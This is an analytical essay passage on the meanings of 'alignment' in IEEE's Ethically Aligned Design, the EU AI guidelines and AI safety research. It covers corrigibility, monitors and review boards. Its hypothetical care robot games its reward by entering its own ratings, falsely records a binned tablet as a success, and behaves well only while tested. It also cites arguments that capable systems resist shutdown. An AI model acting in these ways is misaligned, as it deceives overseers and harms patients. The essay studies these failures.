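In 2014, Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one possible remedy. A machine observes someone's behaviour and infers what goal would explain it. IEEE's committee on embedding values later gave a similar task to human researchers, who were to observe a community and record its norms. Both approaches have trouble with people who do not live up to their own standards. Nurses who tell relatives about a refusal, although they think this is wrong, would mislead Russell's machine as easily as they would IEEE's observers. In slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the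 risks of powerful technologies, Russell lists the obvious difficulties: people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and values differ between individuals and cultures.

The same slides propose that a machine should begin with a wide range of guesses about what people value and be cautious while it is unsure. A care robot built this way would not message a patient's daughter just to find out how much the patient minds that.

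In late 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made its technical research agenda about aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, with human interests. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* describes the central problem as making sure that the objectives people specify are correct, and limiting the damage if they are not. Since even a program that rewrites its own objectives does so only because of its original code, MIRI does not expect a "ghost in the machine" to rebel.

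In 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower definition, called intent alignment, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This separates what a system is trying to do from how well it succeeds, so a robot that misunderstands a nurse's request can still be aligned with her. Christiano's definition appeared after the first two versions of EAD, so it could not have influenced them.

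In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell also corrects a common misreading of "value alignment", replying that nobody he knows in the field expects to put a single universal set of human values into a machine. IEEE's committee had also rejected a universal list. It left the search for norms mainly to designers, whereas Russell wants the machine itself to find out what people want.

### Two meanings in Version 1

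IEEE published Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016. In the executive summary, IEEE wrote that AI technologies must be "aligned to humans in terms of our moral values and ethical principles". A few lines later, it wrote of aligning "the creation" of these systems with the values of users and society. "Aligned" could therefore describe either a finished machine or the process of making it. The title suggests the process, since "aligned" modifies "design".

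The summary gives no source for the word "aligned". IEEE may have taken it from AI safety, but "aligned with our values" is also a common phrase in business, so a committee could easily have chosen the word without reading Russell.

Some of the volunteers knew the AI safety usage. In the chapter on embedding values, the committee wrote that research on machines sensitive to human norms "goes under many names". It listed "machine ethics", "moral machines" and "computational ethics" alongside "value alignment", "safe AI" and "friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, coined the last term.

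Machine ethics and value alignment were apparently not yet a single field. Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation* describes workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, where leading participants in both areas looked for ways to collaborate. The participants also disagreed about whether work on the safety of present systems would help to control far more capable ones.

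The committee on embedding values used "alignment" mainly for similarity between an agent's norms and a community's, and suggested that compatibility might be a better goal. Twenty pages later, a committee led by Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute used the word differently. It wrote about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and discussed how difficult it would be to align AI systems "with the interests of the operators".

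AI safety researchers noticed the connection. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people in the field, the post *IEEE released the first draft of their AI ethics guide* reproduced the AGI chapter's summary and noted that IEEE had thanked MIRI for its work.

### What the AGI committee recommended

The committee's main worry was that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective could do great harm. It took several examples of possible failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. Applied to the care robot, they might look like this:

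- **Control of the reward.** The robot receives points when nurses rate it highly, and it learns to enter the ratings itself.
- **A change of surroundings.** The robot learned in a quiet test flat and misreads patients in a noisy home.
- **Unsafe exploration.** The robot withholds a tablet to see what happens.

IEEE's AGI committee also repeated the argument that sufficiently capable systems will by default seek resources and try to preserve themselves. It recommended that developers make systems "corrigible", meaning that operators can shut them down and modify them, and that the systems help or at least do not resist.

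The committee thought that how hard a system is to align would depend largely on how it was developed. It compared AI with the human brain, which natural selection produced by keeping whatever worked. Nobody designed the brain to be understandable, and making one trustworthy with large resources and unchecked power would be a formidable engineering task. Systems produced by brute-force search might be just as hard to make trustworthy. At the other extreme, the committee imagined a perfectly rational system that people could understand. It expected real systems to fall in between and to combine human design with methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps to reduce its errors.

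For this reason it called for safety to influence the choice of method from the start. Its analogy was the programming language C, which marks the end of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This saved memory and made the code more elegant, but left C programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, in which data are written past the memory set aside for them. Attackers still exploited this weakness decades later.

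Design for values is based on much the same advice, that developers should act before early decisions become too hard to reverse. But Friedman or van de Poel would worry that a finished product favours the wrong values, whereas the AGI committee worried that nobody would be able to give a finished system the right values.

The committee's standard, "safe by design", is stricter than the EU expert group's white and black lists. A system is safe by design if its safety precautions are expected to be unnecessary when everything goes according to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators fails this test even if restrictions on its actions prevent the manipulation. Suppose the care robot keeps trying to message the patient's daughter and a monitor blocks every attempt. The robot complies with the black list but fails the committee's standard, because its design should have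 made the monitor unnecessary. The committee still wanted monitors, tripwires and closed test environments as fail-safes in addition to a sound design.

It also recommended independent review boards for projects that aim at very capable systems. A board would follow a project from the beginning and agree in advance which events call for a special review, such as rapid self-improvement, a failure of corrigibility or results far above expectations. The committee said researchers should be able to tell the wider AI community, without fear of retaliation, that their laboratory neglects safety. It favoured openness about safety research but was less sure about publishing other results, because that could also create risks.

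The committee spoke of aligning systems with operators' interests, but it did not think that serving the operators was enough. It adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that highly capable AI should benefit everyone and serve ethical ideals that most people share. It also recommended designs that would lead to good outcomes whatever the moral character of the people in charge. The two aims conflict, because a system that always obeys its operators will do whatever harm they ask of it. The committee did not explain how a system could accept every correction from its operators and still produce good outcomes when those operators are immoral.

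### What happened to the chapter

The 2019 First Edition omits the chapter. IEEE explains in the acknowledgements that it had to leave out three committees' chapters "for timing reasons". These covered AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual reality and related technologies), and could appear in EAD or another IEEE publication once they had passed review.

There is little evidence that IEEE found talk of superintelligence embarrassing. IEEE also postponed the chapter on extended reality, a subject unlikely to embarrass anyone. Mallah remained on the initiative's executive committee, and IEEE thanked him and Bourgon by name.

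IEEE set up a separate programme to continue the work of the extended reality chapter, and that programme has produced white papers on subjects such as anonymity and virtual clones. IEEE does not appear to have published the AGI chapter since.

Safety returns in another form in the Global Initiative 2.0, the next phase of the project. IEEE promises a "Safety First Principle", a report on "Safety by Design" and a community of "AI Safety Champions" on the initiative's page. The examples there concern generative AI, disinformation and toolkits for industry and government. The page does not mention AGI, corrigibility or the missing chapter, so the similar vocabulary is weak evidence that IEEE resumed the committee's work.

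Omitting the AGI chapter changed what "aligned" could mean to a reader of EAD. In its introduction to the First Edition, IEEE writes that people will get the full benefit of AI only if it is "aligned with society's defined values and ethical principles". Readers of that statement no longer had the chapter's explanation of how a system might pursue a goal that nobody had defined.

### The EU group's footnote on self-improving AI

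Both meanings also appear in the December 2018 draft by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group used the everyday sense when it wrote that identifying individuals, for example to detect fraud, can be "aligned with ethical principles". The AI safety sense appears two pages later, in a subsection on potential longer-term concerns.

The group warned at the start of that subsection that it had been "highly controversial" among the members, who had not reached agreement and wanted the public's views. The group wrote that AI still depended on well-trained people to specify its targets precisely, but that some developments that seemed very unlikely could do very great harm. Its three examples were AI with conscious experience, artificial moral agents, and AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision.

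A footnote warns that a self-improving AGI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". Each generation of the system would build the next, with no guarantee that later generations would keep the goals of the first. If so, a developer who followed all the group's advice about linking values to code could vouch only for the first generation's values.

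In a footnote, the group defined a moral agent as a system that reaches moral judgements on its own and acts on them, and warned that developing one could make it harder for humans to keep responsibility. The EU later funded VALAWAI, whose goal of value-aware machines is close to one of the draft's long-term concerns. However, a robot that explains its moral reasoning to a nurse leaves her more control than one that simply acts on it.

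The final guidelines of April 2019 keep a general reminder to watch for long-term risks but drop the explanation of how a system could lose alignment. According to a footnote, some people consider AGI and similar developments examples of such risks, while many others think they are unrealistic.

Häggström (2019) quotes Metzinger's complaint that the guidelines' substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". For the footnote, this is only a slight exaggeration. A developer can investigate a claim about how goals might change during self-improvement, but can do nothing with the fact that experts disagree.

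One member of the group, Jaan Tallinn, had a long-standing interest in the subject. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had also helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. According to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, two of the centre's researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, also advised the group. Tallinn or Metzinger may have brought the concern about alignment into the draft, but the draft does not name the footnote's author.

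The public comments only hint at why the passage shrank. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, told the group not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress", but this was a complaint about the draft's general tone and does not show that the group cut the footnote in response. Those most worried about extreme risks may not have prioritized the passage either. The summary of CSER's *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019) recommends learning from cybersecurity, exploring different degrees of openness, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technical and policy solutions, none of which is specific to AGI.

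The final footnote soon looked dated. In its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reported a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI. The same year, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) discuss her speech in *AI going rogue?*, their review of assumptions about existential risk.

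Europeans still disagree about long-term AI risk, but the dispute has moved from whether the danger is realistic, as the 2019 footnote presented it, to how much priority it should get. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object that AGI and superintelligence receive too much attention while highly capable models already need urgent regulation.

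### What is aligned, and with whom?

The main usages differ in three respects:

| Usage | What is aligned | Whose standard | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD's introductions | The technology and the work of creating it | Users and society | People suffer harm or lose trust, even if the product does what its buyer wanted |
| EAD's chapter on embedding values | An agent's norms | The community in which it works | The agent breaks a norm, or people disapprove of its behaviour |
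| Russell's value alignment | The goal a machine pursues | What people really value | The machine reaches its goal and people regret the result |
| Intent alignment | What a system is trying to do | Its operators | The system works towards something else and may resist correction |

Suppose an employer tells a hiring program to reject everyone over 50 and to give other reasons in the letters. The program obeys, estimating ages from graduation dates because applicants have not stated them. Of the 300 applicants, 60 are over 50, and it rejects them all. It refers two unclear cases to the personnel manager, and it would stop at once if she told it to.

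The program is intent-aligned, because it is trying to do what its operator wants, and it is also corrigible. A more capable version would be worse, since it might learn to infer age from an applicant's hobbies or choice of words.

The hiring program fails the standard in EAD's introductions because it serves its buyer at the expense of people whom society wants to protect. EAD's more specific advice is less clear. Version 1 puts the priorities of the target users above those of an individual client, but the users of a hiring program are recruiters, who may share the employer's prejudice. The same chapter's call to protect vulnerable groups helps the applicants more. So does the First Edition's appeal to the laws and norms of the population, since age discrimination in hiring is generally illegal in the EU.

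In Russell's sense, we cannot say whether the hiring program is aligned until someone decides whose values count. The employer has no regrets about the result, but the 60 applicants would if they knew. Russell acknowledges in his slides that people's values differ. Even a perfect record of what everyone wanted would not resolve the conflict in the hiring case, because someone would still have to decide whose wishes the program should go against.

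Defenders of intent alignment can reply that their definition separates the technical problem of getting a system to try to do what someone wants from the moral and political problem of whose wishes it should serve, and does not imply that an aligned system behaves ethically. The distinction is useful here because it places the fault with the employer. Making the program better at following instructions would not help the applicants. The reply fails, however, if a company advertises the program simply as "aligned" rather than "aligned with the employer's instructions", which would be accurate but much less reassuring. Buyers and applicants may take "aligned" on its own in EAD's sense.

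**A care robot that learned the wrong goal**

Suppose a team consults patients, relatives and nurses and agrees that the care robot should help patients take their tablets willingly. The team records how each requirement serves health, autonomy or privacy. It then trains the robot with actors playing patients. A human judge awards a point whenever an actor takes the tablet willingly. The actors always do so after an explanation or two.

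The dispenser is empty at the end of all 1,000 training sessions. A robot earns 1,000 points whether it is trying to help patients take their tablets willingly or only trying to empty the dispenser, so the team cannot tell from the score which goal its robot has learned. Then, in a real home, a patient refuses a tablet and does not change their mind. If the robot has learned to empty the dispenser, it may drop the tablet in the bin and record a success.

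Nobody asked for this, and none of the team's documents contains the mistake. The design was ethically aligned in the sense that the team followed the process carefully, but it produced a robot that is not ethically aligned. The robot also fails by the standard of intent alignment, because it is trying to do something its operators do not want. The EU draft's footnote described a similar loss of alignment in an AGI that rewrites itself, but in the care robot, ordinary training on too narrow a range of situations is enough to cause the problem.

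The procedures in EAD could catch this fault. Evaluators might stage a final refusal in the test flat and see the tablet in the bin, or a monitor outside the robot might notice that the nurse never received a message. Both depend on someone anticipating the situation, and neither would be reliable against a more capable system that recognised a test and behaved well until the test ended. The AGI committee's advice that people should be able to understand a system's reasoning is most useful against such a system, because it does not rely on behaviour alone.

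The two cases need different remedies. The employer must withdraw the instruction, or be forced to by law, whereas the robot's designers need to change its training. Another round of patient interviews would help the designers only if it happened to reveal the missing situation.

The methods can still support each other. Umbrello and De Bellis argued for bringing value sensitive design to intelligent agents in a chapter written for a book on AI safety. A team can use their approach to find out what it wants from a robot, then use AI safety techniques to check whether the robot is trying to do it.

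### A common adjective or a brand name?

Much of the available evidence suggests that "ethically aligned" remained the name of a document. If EAD had changed how people generally talk about AI, writers should have come to describe systems as "ethically aligned" without thinking of IEEE.

The earliest press coverage treated "ethically aligned" as IEEE's own phrase. Two days after the release of Version 1, Kaufman (2016) put the words in quotation marks in *IEEE Publishes First Draft Guidelines for ‘Ethically Aligned’ AI*. When she described the aim herself, she used the more familiar expression "ethically designed" systems.

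IEEE then used the name for related projects. The First Edition lists an Ethically Aligned Design University Consortium and an Ethically Aligned Design Community. *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, the first in a series of IEEE papers, advises companies on building a culture of AI ethics, including how to hire staff for it and how to assess whether they are ready. In 2024, IEEE-USA, the association's American branch, referred to EAD as a report on the "cultural and behavioral change" that organisations need, which describes the business paper better than the First Edition's chapters on norms and law. So even within IEEE, the name could mean AI ethics in general and did not always refer to the original content.

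In agent and software research, the best evidence against the brand-name view is a 2019 study by Vakkuri and colleagues, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, whose title applies the phrase to a type of design. But the researchers borrowed the title from EAD, which they cite, and took part of their concept of accountability from it too. This shows that they knew the document, but not that the adjective had entered general use.

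Agent researchers who needed a technical term mostly chose one other than "ethically aligned". Sierra and colleagues' *Value alignment* and *Measuring Value Alignment*, the 2023 paper that revised such a measure, both use the term Russell had used in 2014. Version 1 of EAD used it too and may have helped make it familiar, but IEEE did not introduce it.

Lower-case uses of "ethically aligned" in later papers would be hard to trace to EAD, because the meaning is obvious from the two words. For example, the EU draft says that identifying people can be "aligned with ethical principles". Several members of the group had worked on EAD, so the wording might echo it, but someone who had never heard of IEEE could have written the same sentence. Definitions of alignment that mention human values are also hard to trace, because they could just as easily come from Russell.

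A better test would be to count how often papers used "ethically aligned" before and after December 2016, excluding those that cite or name EAD. If the phrase became more common in the remaining papers relative to similar phrases such as "ethically designed", that would suggest it had spread beyond its source. The evidence would be stronger if those papers also used something specific to EAD, such as its three-step procedure.

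IEEE now seems to use the term "ethically aligned" less. The term does not appear in the description of the Global Initiative 2.0, which covers ethics, safety and the IEEE 7000 series.
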